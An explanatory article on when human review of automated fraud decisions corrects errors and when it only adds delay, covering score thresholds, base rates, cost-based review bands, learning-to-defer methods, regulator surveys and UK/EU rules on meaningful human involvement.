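# Human Review of Automated Fraud Decisions: When It Corrects Errors and When It Only Adds Delay

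## How automated fraud decisions work and where people enter

Automated fraud detection uses software to estimate whether a payment, claim or account is fraudulent, and to act on the estimate. Banks, online shops, payment companies, gig-work platforms and benefit agencies rely on it mainly because of volume, since no workforce could look at every card payment. In the United Kingdom, card fraud cost £594.9 million across 3.78 million confirmed cases in 2025, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. That year the industry stopped about 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment.

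Most automated fraud systems leave some decisions to a person. This reviewer, usually called a fraud analyst at banks and shops and a caseworker or investigator at public agencies, examines cases the software has flagged and decides what happens to them. Defenders of human review say it protects against the software's mistakes. Sceptics think reviewers mostly approve whatever the software proposed, so the customer gets the same answer a few days later. Either view could be right, depending on the queue of cases. An organisation can find out by asking whether outcomes would differ without the reviewer and, if so, whether the difference is worth the wait.

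### One card payment

Suppose a customer orders headphones online. The shop's software has the amount, the billing and shipping addresses, the device and browser, the rough location of the internet connection and any history the card or account has with the shop. A model trained on past transactions uses this information to calculate a fraud score, which estimates how likely the order is to be fraudulent.

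Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, described how one large online merchant uses such a score, which runs from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves transactions that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and refuses those over 617 (3.2%). The remaining transactions, roughly 15%, fall in the review band, the range of scores in which a person decides. The merchant also has its own rules that send some payments to review regardless of their score.

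The general form of the procedure has two thresholds, θ₁ and θ₂. With R(x) for the score of payment x, it is the rule set out in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026):

$$D(x)=\begin{cases}\text{approve} & \text{if } R(x)<\theta_1\\ \text{review} & \text{if } \theta_1\le R(x)<\theta_2\\ \text{refuse} & \text{if } R(x)\ge\theta_2\end{cases}$$

Someone has to choose the two thresholds, ideally by weighing what each kind of mistake costs. Many small shops start from a payment company's defaults. Stripe's fraud product, documented in *Transaction risk prevention*, scores payments from 0 to 99. By default, it blocks payments that score 75 or above and allows those that score 65 to 74, though a shop on a suitable plan can send the second group to a review queue instead. Shops can also add rules. One example in Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* sends every prepaid-card payment above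 1,000 US dollars to review, and another asks new customers for 3D Secure, an extra identity check by the card's bank. An alert is a case that a model or a rule has flagged as possibly fraudulent.

If the headphones order falls in the band, an analyst at the merchant can approve, reject, or escalate it. An escalated case goes to a more senior analyst, who may do further research or call the customer to ask whether they placed the order. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, this deeper review is much more likely to reach the right answer but takes far more time. A reviewer's decision is called an override when it differs from the outcome the software proposed.

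According to Stripe's *Review payments*, payments in the review queue have typically gone through already, unless the shop authorises the card first and collects the money later. The reviewer's main power over a completed payment is to refund it. For headphones this hardly matters, because the parcel has not left the warehouse. A shop selling downloads must either deliver them before anyone reviews the payment or make legitimate customers wait. A reviewer who refunds a payment and also reports it as fraud adds the card and email address to the shop's block lists, so a mistaken report can block the same customer's next order too.

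Banks and card networks usually feed a reviewer's findings back into the detection system as new rules or as data for retraining the model, according to *FAA Framework* (2025), which proposes using a large language model to investigate cases. Reviewers therefore shape later scores, including scores on payments that no person will see.

### Why most alerts are false

A yes-or-no fraud decision has four possible outcomes. A true positive is a fraudulent payment that the system treats as fraud, and a true negative is a legitimate payment that it lets through. A false positive is a legitimate payment that it treats as fraud, and the shop may lose the sale and perhaps the customer for good. A false negative is a fraudulent payment that it lets through. The real cardholder then disputes the charge, and the shop loses the goods, returns the money and pays a surcharge.

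How often each occurs depends heavily on how common fraud is (the base rate). For example, a detector might screen 1,000,000 payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and catch 80% of the fraud while flagging 1% of the good payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent (1,000) | 800 true positives | 200 false negatives |
| Legitimate (999,000) | 9,990 false positives | 989,010 true negatives |

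The detector raises 10,790 alerts and 800 of them are real. Its precision, the share of flagged cases that really are fraud, is about 7%. This surprises people who have heard that the detector is wrong about only 1% of good payments, but the two percentages have different denominators. One per cent of a very large group of honest customers is still many more people than 80% of a tiny group of thieves. With π for the base rate, r for the share of fraud caught (the recall) and f for the share of good payments flagged (the false positive rate):

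$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Overall accuracy isn't a useful measure here, because this detector gets about 99.0% of payments right, while a system that approved every payment and caught no fraud would get 99.9% right.

If anything, the example overstates the detector's precision. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, about 17.06 million of 111.05 billion card payments in 2024 were fraudulent, or 0.015%. The rate for remote payments, mostly online ones, was 0.068%. The same detector would have a precision of about 5% on remote payments and about 1% on all card payments.

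Human review is attractive because a shop that refused every flagged order would turn away more than twelve good customers for each fraud it stopped, and a person looking at the order history can often tell them apart. But those 9,990 good customers also make up most of the review queue. At an assumed five minutes a case, 10,790 alerts take about 900 hours to review, most of it spent confirming that nothing is wrong.

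Raising the threshold shortens the queue but lets more fraud past, and the trade-off can be poor. In *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a model trained on synthetic bank-account applications, generated from real, anonymised ones, caught 57.9% of the fraud when its threshold was set to flag 5% of legitimate applicants. *FiFAR* also limits how many cases each reviewer can process in a day, which simpler accounts of review leave out. Automatic approval can increase the share of fraud in the queue by removing most legitimate transactions before review. Even after this step, only 15% of the transactions that Amarasinghe and colleagues gave their analysts were fraudulent.

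### Freezes, suspensions and deactivations

The same steps (data, a signal of suspicion, an outcome) apply when someone could lose an account or an income. The main difference is what happens while the case waits for a decision. An organisation places a hold when it stops a payment, account or benefit until someone decides.

Two account-freeze cases from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) differ in whether a person was involved in the process. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) on Wells Fargo, where employees were involved, covers 2011 to 2016. The bank's software flagged accounts with suspicious deposits for employees to review. When the bank believed a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze the whole account and the customer's other accounts. Customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average. The bank later switched to holding only the suspect deposit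 where it could.

Bank of America's case involved customers who received unemployment benefits on prepaid cards and reported that someone had taken money from the cards. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) on that bank, an investigation until September 2020 could include checking where the transaction took place, looking at cash-machine footage and contacting the cardholder. Then reports surged, and the bank replaced these investigations with an automated filter that had three indicators. If a report met any one of them, the bank automatically rejected it and, for most of the period, froze the account. The bank had conceded in an internal presentation that establishing fraud required a detailed look at each account, "which given the volume, is unmanageable". Both banks accepted the orders without admitting or denying the findings.

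A full review queue can eliminate human review altogether, but keeping a person involved does not by itself limit the damage. Wells Fargo's employees were involved, and the freeze still covered far more than the suspected fraud. How much to freeze is a separate decision from who reviews the case. In September 2026, India's central bank proposed freezing only the disputed funds and giving customers 20 days to prove the transaction, as Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026) reported.

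An agency can suspend a benefit without using a fraud score. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, used travel records to look for families who had left the country while still claiming child benefit. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the first rollout produced 23,794 enquiries. Some of the records were airline bookings that the families had never used. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that payments stopped for roughly 23,800 families, of whom about 9,600 proved ineligible and about 13,700 had done nothing to lose the benefit. That is a precision of 40%, more than five times the figure in the worked example. A shop might be satisfied with that precision, but HMRC stopped the payments before it knew the families' circumstances, so each false positive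 left a household without the money.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) involves a person earlier in the process. A model flags some requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main UK benefit for people on low incomes. A caseworker then reviews each flagged claim, and no decision is automated, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*.

A delivery platform's records might show that a courier marked several orders as delivered while the courier's phone was two streets away. The platform's software might combine this location trace with customers' refund claims and flag the account. The platform can then ask for an explanation, suspend the courier during a review, or deactivate the account, which ends the courier's access to work. The trace is consistent with theft, but also with a weak satellite signal between tall buildings. A reviewer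 who has the delivery photographs might settle the question in a minute, but one who sees only the software's score and the trace can add little.

### Four places for a person

A person can first review a decision before it takes effect. A reviewer at this point can correct both kinds of error with little harm, since a good payment that the software wrongly flagged only goes through late. But the reviewer sees only the cases the software sends, so nobody reviews the 200 missed frauds in the worked example. Timing also matters in law. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Under draft UK guidance, summarised in the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the person should review the decision while it can still be changed. Put simply, meaningful human involvement is review by someone who has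 the information, competence and authority to change the outcome, and who uses them.

A temporary hold keeps the money where it is, so a reviewer can still prevent the loss if the case is fraud or release the funds if it is not. But releasing the funds does not undo the harm caused by the delay. Some of the Bank of America customers with frozen cards missed bills and ran up late fees, and some faced eviction or the repossession of a car.

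In an appeals process, a person reviews a decision only after somebody complains. The review can reverse false positives and may reveal facts the software never had, such as an unused boarding pass. Nobody appeals a fraud that succeeded, although the victim may dispute it. People also can't appeal unless they know there is something to contest. Bank of America's letters to Californian cardholders at first told them that their claims had been rejected but not that their accounts had been frozen, and cardholders spent hours a day on the phone trying to get their accounts back. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the original decisions were right.

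Then there are sample audits, in which people re-examine a selection of past decisions. An audit usually comes too late for the individual, but it can reach cases that no alert ever touched and so correct the thresholds and rules. Card fraud teams routinely review some randomly chosen transactions whatever their score, according to *FAA Framework*. DWP uses a random sample to test its model: in DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model was around three times better at identifying fraud risk than random selection, with human decision makers' findings as the measure. (If those decision makers share a blind spot with the model, the comparison will not reveal it.)

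Random audits are much better at exposing false alarms than missed frauds. In the worked example, a sample of 100 alerts would contain about 93 false ones, while a sample of 10,000 payments that the detector left alone would contain, on average, two frauds. Victims' complaints partly make up for this, because a missed card fraud tends to show up on somebody's statement. A refused payment does not, and the shop may never learn that the customer was honest. To measure the reviewers' accuracy, an organisation can slip known-answer cases, whose correct outcomes it already has on file, into the queue.

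### What changes without the reviewer

Without a reviewer, the system's default determines what happens to alerts. Stripe allows elevated-risk payments by default, while Bank of America's filter rejected claims and froze accounts. The worked example shows how much the default matters, assuming a reviewer who correctly judges nine in ten fraudulent alerts and nine in ten legitimate ones.

| What happens to the 10,790 alerts | Good payments refused | Frauds that get through | Cases that wait |
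|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses all of them | 9,990 | 200 | 0 |
| Software approves all of them | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Reviewer is right nine times in ten | 999 | 280 | 10,790 |
| Reviewer confirms every alert | 9,990 | 200 | 10,790 |

The careful reviewer approves 8,991 good payments that automatic refusal would have blocked, but also lets through 80 frauds that it would have stopped. Compared with automatic approval, the same reviewer stops 720 frauds but turns away 999 honest customers. Whether either trade-off justifies delaying 10,790 payments depends on how much harm a refusal, a fraud and a day's delay each cause, and that harm is very different for headphones and for rent money.

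The last row shows the case sceptics have in mind. Its first two figures match those for automatic refusal, so the reviewer has added only delay. Human review can come to produce these results through automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. A reviewer who confirms nearly every alert may be failing to check, but the detector may also be nearly always right. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases whose true outcome is known.

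## How firms decide which cases a person reviews

Reviewers can correct only the mistakes that reach them, so the value of human review depends heavily on which cases the firm sends for review. A firm can set score thresholds by hand, calculate them from the cost of each kind of mistake, or train a second model to predict whether a particular reviewer would do better than the software on a particular case. Hand-set thresholds are easy to run because they require no information about the reviewers, but a firm can use them for years without checking whether reviewers are getting the cases where they help.

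### Fixed thresholds and added rules

The simplest method uses the two score thresholds and the added rules described earlier. To choose the thresholds, a firm might decide how many honest customers it is willing to bother. The *FiFAR* model used a threshold chosen this way, which flagged 5% of legitimate applicants. Or the firm might consider how many cases its staff can review. If five analysts can clear 300 cases a day, it moves the lower threshold until they receive about that many.

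Either way, the threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, while fraud keeps changing. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) report that the same kind of model caught 57.9% of the fraud in the month when they set its threshold, but 52.1% over a longer and mostly later period with the threshold unchanged. A firm watching only its review queue could easily overlook such a drop, because missed frauds raise no alerts.

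A fixed band also ignores the order's value, so a 15-euro order and a 1,500-euro order with the same score get the same treatment unless a rule separates them. A middling score means only that the model's prediction is uncertain. The firm hopes a person will be more certain, but some orders are ambiguous, and an analyst looking at the same mismatched address may be guessing too.

### Thresholds from expected cost

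It is easiest to start without a reviewer. Let p be the probability that an order is fraudulent, M the cost of missing a fraud, and W the cost of wrongly refusing a good order. Approving the order loses pM on average and refusing it loses (1−p)W, so refusal is the better automatic decision once

$$p\ge\frac{W}{M+W}$$

Alves and colleagues ran this rule backwards. They had no cost figures from a bank, so they started from the 5% limit on flagged honest applicants and worked out which costs would justify the resulting threshold. On their calculation, rejecting an honest applicant costs 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudulent one, or roughly one-eighteenth. Any firm that picks a threshold has implicitly set a price like this, whether or not anyone there would defend it. (The price also depends on the model. A different model with the same 5% limit would imply a different ratio for the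 same task, so 0.057 says little about any bank's real losses.)

A reviewer adds a third option with its own expected loss. Suppose the reviewer catches a share h of fraudulent orders and wrongly refuses a share q of good ones, and that the review costs c in labour and delay. Review is worthwhile when

$$\min\{pM,\,(1-p)W\}\;>\;p(1-h)M+(1-p)qW+c$$

The left side is the expected loss from the best automatic decision. The right side is the expected loss after review, from frauds the reviewer misses and good orders the reviewer refuses, plus the cost of the review.

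Take an order for 200 euros. Assume that a missed fraud costs the shop 600 euros in all and that a wrongly refused order costs it 160. The reviewer catches 49% of fraud and wrongly refuses 12% of good orders, rates that come from an experiment with a merchant's fraud analysts. Leaving out labour and delay for the moment, the expected loss after review is

$$0.51\times600\,p+0.12\times160\,(1-p)=19.2+286.8\,p$$

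The loss from review is lower than the loss from approving, 600p, when p is above 19.2/313.2, or about 6%. It is lower than the loss from refusing, 160(1−p), when p is below 140.8/446.8, or about 32%. So review helps only between those two probabilities, even if it is instant and free.

| Probability of fraud | Approve automatically | Refuse automatically | Review, before labour and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
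| 2% | **€12** | €157 | €25 |
| 10% | €60 | €144 | **€48** |
| 21% | €126 | €126 | **€79** |
| 30% | €180 | €112 | **€105** |
| 50% | €300 | **€80** | €163 |

Below the band, the errors that review adds cost more than the errors it removes. In the 2% row, 20 of every 1,000 orders are fraudulent and 980 are good. The reviewer stops about 10 frauds, which saves about 5,900 euros, but turns away about 118 good customers, which costs about 18,800 euros. Above the band, the problem is the fraud that the reviewer misses. At 50%, 500 of every 1,000 orders are fraudulent, and the reviewer lets through 255 that automatic refusal would have stopped.

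Labour and delay narrow the band from both ends. If each review costs 10 euros, the band runs from about 9% to 29%. Review can save at most about 47 euros on this order, at the point near 21% where approving and refusing are equally bad, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile. If the shop's losses scale with the price, review can save at most about 4.70 euros on a 20-euro order, and a few minutes of an analyst's time could easily cost that much.

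The band also depends on how good the reviewer is. Ignoring labour and delay, its limits in terms of the odds of fraud are

$$\frac{qW}{hM}<\frac{p}{1-p}<\frac{(1-q)W}{(1-h)M}$$

A band exists whenever h is larger than q, meaning the reviewer refuses frauds more often than good orders with the same score. If the two rates are equal, the reviewer's answers add no information to the score, and there is no band. For the careful reviewer in the earlier example, who is right nine times in ten on both frauds and good orders, the band would run from about 3% to 71%.

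The 160 euros in the example covers only the shop's loss. The customer's loss can be far larger, for instance when the money is for rent. If W rose to 600 euros, equal to the cost of a missed fraud, the review band would move to between about 20% and 63%. The firm would approve more of the doubtful cases outright, and it would send a person many cases that it now refuses automatically. A cost rule that counts only the firm's own losses can therefore withhold review from the people who most need it, even if the firm calculates correctly.

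All of this assumes that the reviewer's error rates are the same at every fraud probability, which is almost certainly untrue. The 49% and 12% are averages over a particular mix of cases, and a good order that looks suspicious to the model will often look suspicious to a person for the same reasons. If so, the reviewer wrongly refuses more than 12% of good orders near the top of the band, and review is worth less there than calculated. A firm with enough past cases can estimate both rates separately for each range of scores.

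The rule also requires real probabilities, so the firm has to check what share of past orders with similar scores turned out to be fraudulent. A score of 500 out of 1,000 does not mean a 50% chance of fraud. The models that Alves and colleagues trained for this purpose were off by 1.1 to 4.8 percentage points on average, measured on data weighted by the cost of errors. An error of that size matters a great deal near a threshold of 6%, but little at 50%.

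### Learning to defer

This simple form of the cost rule assumes that reviewers are interchangeable and that each is equally good at every case. Learning to defer, a family of machine-learning methods, drops both assumptions. The software learns from past decisions when to hand a case to a person and, in newer versions, which person to choose.

Learning to defer grew out of rejection learning, which dates back to 1970. In rejection learning, the model hands over any case on which its uncertainty passes a threshold, much like a review band. This rule ignores the reviewer's accuracy. If the model is right 60% of the time on a certain kind of order, handing those orders to an analyst who is right 55% of the time makes things worse. But it can make sense to hand over a case on which the model is 80% reliable if a specialist in that type of fraud is right 95% of the time. Learning to defer estimates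 how likely the model and the reviewer each are to be right, and gives the case to whichever is more likely.

This method is hard to use in an actual fraud team. If one analyst is better than the model and all her colleagues at everything, it sends her every case. Earlier methods for teams also counted all errors equally and assumed a training set in which every analyst had judged every case, whereas in an ordinary queue only one person looks at each alert.

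Alves and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed DeCCaF (deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework) to deal with these problems.

1. A screening model scores all applications for bank accounts and raises alerts. The remaining steps concern only the alerts.
2. A classifier trained on past alerts estimates the probability that each new one is fraudulent, and hence the probability that an automatic decision would be right.
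3. A "human expertise model" takes the details of a case together with the identity of a reviewer, and estimates the probability that this reviewer would decide it correctly. It learns from past alerts, each with a single reviewer's decision and the true outcome. One model covers the whole team, which helps when there is little data on each person.
4. A solver takes a batch of alerts, such as one day's, and assigns all of them at once.

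The last step is where the capacity limits come in. Write P(i,j) for the estimated probability that decision-maker j gets case i right, counting the classifier as one of the decision-makers. Let A(i,j) be 1 if j receives the case and 0 otherwise, and let H(j) be the number of cases that j can take in the batch. The solver looks for the assignment that achieves

$$\max_{A}\sum_i\sum_j P(i,j)\,A(i,j)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j A(i,j)=1\ \text{ for each } i,\qquad \sum_i A(i,j)=H(j)\ \text{ for each } j$$

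Each case goes to exactly one decision-maker, and each decision-maker receives a fixed number of cases. Costs are accounted for earlier, when both models are trained with more weight on the cases where a mistake is more expensive.

Assigning a batch of alerts together can produce more correct decisions than assigning them one at a time. Suppose there are two alerts and two analysts, each with time for one alert. Ana would be right with probability 0.95 on the first alert and 0.90 on the second. Ben would be right with probability 0.90 on the first and 0.60 on the second. A method that goes through the alerts in order gives the first to Ana, because she is more likely to get it right, and leaves the second to Ben, for 1.55 expected correct decisions. Giving the first to Ben and the second to Ana raises the total to 1.80, because her advantage over Ben is much larger on the second alert.

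The tests used one million synthetic bank-account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. Nine reviewers and the classifier each decided about a tenth of the alerts. Alves and colleagues created six scenarios by varying how many alerts the screening model raised and how heavily a false positive counted relative to a missed fraud. They ran each scenario with 25 combinations of training data and quotas. The table shows the three scenarios in which the screening model flagged 5% of legitimate applicants. Its figures are the average weighted total of errors per 100 alerts, with one missed fraud counted as 1.

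| Cost of a false positive | Refuse every alert | Classifier alone | Random assignment | Older learning-to-defer method | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0114 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.057 | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 0.285 | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |

Alves and colleagues report that DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. The saving ranged from about 1% to 19% across the six scenarios when compared with assigning alerts at random, which is the realistic alternative for many teams. In the scenario with the 1% saving, the method did no better than chance. The human expertise model could not reliably predict which decisions a reviewer would get right in that cost setting, so the solver had little useful information for assigning alerts.

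The reviewers were synthetic. A program generated their decisions by taking the true answer to each case and flipping it with a probability that depended on the applicant's details and the screening model's score. The main reason for using synthetic reviewers is that there is no large public record of several real analysts working through the same kind of alert. *FiFAR* likewise uses 50 synthetic analysts, and OpenL2D, a related software framework, lets others generate more.

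The reviewers were simulated, which limits what the results can prove. The program only produced reviewers whose decisions cost less, on average, than refusing every alert. Their usefulness was therefore assumed, and the gap between the first column and the others is partly a result of that assumption. Their errors also followed a fixed formula based on recorded data, which a model can learn, whereas a real analyst gets tired, phones a customer, or remembers a similar case from last week. The simulated error rates are at least not absurd. In the last row of the table, the cost ratio is 0.285, close to the 0.27 of the 200-euro order. The simulated reviewers in that row caught about 51% of the fraud among the alerts and wrongly refused about 19% of the legitimate applications, so they were slightly worse than the reviewer in that example.

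The tests also don't show how many cases people should review. Each decision-maker had a quota to fill, including the classifier, which could have handled every alert at almost no cost. The objective doesn't include labour or delay. DeCCaF distributes cases among reviewers a firm has already decided to employ, and the firm still needs something like the cost rule to decide how many cases to send them.

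To use the system, a firm would need the true outcomes of past cases, including those its reviewers refused, but it often never learns the outcomes for refused customers. It would also need to take care when judging its staff. Alves and colleagues point out that the system may send the hardest cases to the best analyst, whose measured accuracy would then fall while a colleague's rose. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and provides new training data.

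Staff shortages are also a problem for some versions of learning to defer, which allow the classifier to be inaccurate on the kinds of cases that people normally handle. If half the team is ill, the classifier has to decide the cases it is worst at. DeCCaF trains its classifier on all alerts, which should make it a better substitute for absent reviewers.

### What firms say about their own systems

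For their 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asked firms how automated their AI systems were. A third of the 118 firms that responded used AI to detect fraud. The firms said that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. They described 24% as semi-autonomous, meaning the system makes a range of decisions itself but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to people. A fraud system with a review band closely fits this definition. The survey's wording is 24% "of those", which taken literally means 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all uses.

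Those figures are now two years old. The two regulators published a new survey in October 2026, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives its results for AI agents, which can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents. The shares by level of autonomy were 80% for agents that support human decisions, 46% for agents that act within predefined rules, 22% for agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% for agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% of firms used agents for sensitive tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or planned to within a year.

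The two 2% figures measure different things, so they do not show that nothing has changed. The 2024 figure is a share of AI uses, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms, which could choose more than one answer. The 2026 question is also about agents, and a conventional fraud model that blocks a card payment in a fraction of a second may not count as one. A firm could therefore truthfully report having no broadly autonomous agents while such a model refuses thousands of its customers a day. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also notes that the sample and scope changed between the surveys and that the results describe only the firms that took part.

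In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive reported. The 93% and the regulators' 2% could both be accurate if the first includes any freedom to act and the second includes only broad freedom to act with little human involvement.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) covers far more countries. Of its 352 industry respondents, 57% were at least piloting AI for fraud detection and 52% were adopting agents, though more than half of those adopting agents were still piloting them. These figures measure how far firms have adopted a technology, not how much it decides. Firms do seem uneasy about the direction, since 55% named loss of human oversight among the top risks. The respondents were volunteers who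 assessed themselves, and a relatively large share came from small firms. Berchem, in *An eye on AI in financial services*, highlights the survey's warning that errors become harder to detect, and may spread faster, as decision-making becomes more automated.

### From systems to decisions

Even an accurate label for a system can misdescribe some of the individual decisions that customers experience. The online merchant described earlier could fairly call its whole system "semi-autonomous" or "human in the loop", but either label is wrong for the 3% of transactions that the software refuses outright, because no person looks at them.

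A case labeled as reviewed by a person can also include decisions that no person reviewed. One alert often has several consequences. An analyst may decide whether to refund a payment while the software automatically adds the card to a block list. At Wells Fargo, employees reviewed a deposit, but the freeze that followed usually covered far more than that deposit. A reviewer may also run out of time. If the software approves or refuses any case that has waited 24 hours, that decision is automatic, even though the system's records show that the case went to a human queue.

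A firm can identify these decisions with a decision-level inventory, which lists each consequence the system can impose. Each entry records when the consequence takes effect, what happens if nobody acts in time, and who can change the result. Part of the inventory for an imaginary online marketplace might look like this.

| Decision | When it takes effect | If nobody acts in time | Who can change it |
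|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse an order above the upper threshold | At once | The refusal stands | Nobody, unless the customer complains |
| Approve or refuse an order in the review band | When an analyst decides | The software approves it after 24 hours | Any fraud analyst |
| Add a card to the block list | As soon as an analyst reports fraud | The card stays blocked | A senior analyst |
| Freeze a seller's payouts | At once | The freeze continues | An investigator at the payment company |

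Only the order in the review band waits for a person's decision, although the marketplace could truthfully say that people review its fraud decisions. The payout freeze withholds the seller's money before the case reaches a person, so a slow investigation has the same effect as a decision against the seller. The marketplace's analysts can't help, since only the payment company can lift the freeze. The inventory should also record how many orders in the band expire before a reviewer decides them. If a third do, the reviewers are deciding far fewer cases than the size of the queue suggests.

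The right-hand column is often the hardest to fill in. In 2024, 46% of the firms in the Bank of England survey said they only partly understood the AI they used, mostly because they had bought it from someone else. A shop that relies on a payment company's default thresholds may not know which of its customers the software refuses, or whether anyone at either company could reverse a refusal.

In October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. They indicate that firms should map where they use AI and be able to explain who oversees it day to day and who is ultimately accountable, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that the FCA found some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who governed them, which left no clear route for challenging a decision when risks emerged.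 Such a firm could learn from a map of its systems that it has a fraud model and an owner for it, but it would have to list the decisions to learn that a seller's payouts can stay frozen indefinitely because a case is sitting in another company's queue.

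## When the law treats a reviewed decision as automated

The marketplace in that example could truthfully tell the seller that an investigator is looking into the frozen payouts. Under data protection law, the freeze can still be a solely automated decision if nobody with the power to change the outcome considered the case before the freeze took effect. The investigator's later review would not make it a human decision, however careful that review is.

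### The test in the EU and the UK

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Automated processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability or behaviour. A fraud score for a driver or an account holder will usually count as profiling.

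An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*.

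The UK's replacement, Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Burges Salmon. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* keeps the category of solely automated decisions but now generally allows organisations to make significant decisions this way, provided they tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The same automatic freeze could therefore be unlawful in Amsterdam but lawful in London, as long as the London customer can actually get a person to intervene.

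Two restrictions remain in the UK. One protects sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The other, which is more likely to affect a fraud team, bars an organisation from taking a solely automated significant decision if it processes the data on the basis of a "recognised legitimate interest". This is a purpose, such as preventing crime, that Parliament has approved in advance, so the organisation need not weigh it against people's rights. A bank that wants software alone to freeze accounts therefore needs another legal basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which does require that weighing.

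The Act doesn't say what a person must do for their involvement to be meaningful. It requires organisations to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and it lets a minister declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

### What the reviewer has to do

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, set out its own criteria in draft guidance dated 31 March 2026. It closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May (ICO, 2026) and has not yet published the final version, so the details could still change.

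The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives the example of an automatic freeze on a bank account over possible fraud. The ICO says this "can be" a significant decision, because it affects the customer's finances and may have knock-on effects elsewhere. That wording allows for freezes that hardly matter, perhaps on a dormant account that is nearly empty. But the ICO thinks an organisation that can't confidently tell which customers a decision will hurt should give all of them the safeguards, and a bank rarely knows which customers need the money in a frozen account for rent.

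Timing matters most in fraud cases. The reviewer has to get involved before the organisation applies the decision, while the outcome can still change. The engineers who built the model are involved too early to count, because they never saw the case, and a complaints team is involved too late. In another of the ICO's examples, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at a case unless the customer challenges the decision. The ICO treats those decisions as lacking meaningful human involvement.

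The reviewer must also have the discretion and authority to change the outcome. An analyst who can only add a note to the file while the software refuses the payment has no such authority. A harder case is an analyst who is formally allowed to overrule the software but whose manager sends back every override. In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), consulted on draft guidance about human intervention. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the draft requires assessors to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when the case warrants. The second requirement is hard to check from outside, because a low override rate may only mean that the model is nearly always right.

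Reviewers should also be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. For a fraud analyst, this presumably includes knowing how to read a fraud score and how often alerts are false.

The reviewer should also take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision. Read literally, this covers the data the software used, which may not be what the reviewer needs. In the earlier example of a courier accused of theft, the accusation was based on the location trace, not the delivery photographs that could clear the courier. A reviewer could study the trace carefully and meet this criterion as drafted without ever opening the photographs.

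The ICO rejects spot checks because it wants reviewers to apply the criteria to every decision about a person. If a bank's software freezes 1,000 accounts and staff check 50 of the freezes before they take effect, the other 950 are still solely automated decisions, even though the sample may be an excellent way to find faults in the system. Finally, the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved.

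An ordinary workplace decision can meet this standard. In the ICO's example, a clocking-in system flags an employee for being late too often, and an HR manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. Many fraud queues have the same structure. But the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply the standard unevenly.

None of these criteria measures the reviewer's accuracy. A trained, authorised analyst who reads every file could meet all of them and still make more mistakes than the software. The legal test can establish that a person took part in a decision, but not whether their involvement improved it.

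### Two reviewers who had to agree

The most detailed litigation over fraud review involves the ride-hailing company Uber. Ropes & Gray noted that a British drivers' union, the ADCU, had reportedly seen more than 1,000 cases since 2018 in which drivers said a company had wrongly accused them of fraud and ended their accounts without recourse. The figure counts allegations, whether or not they were proven.

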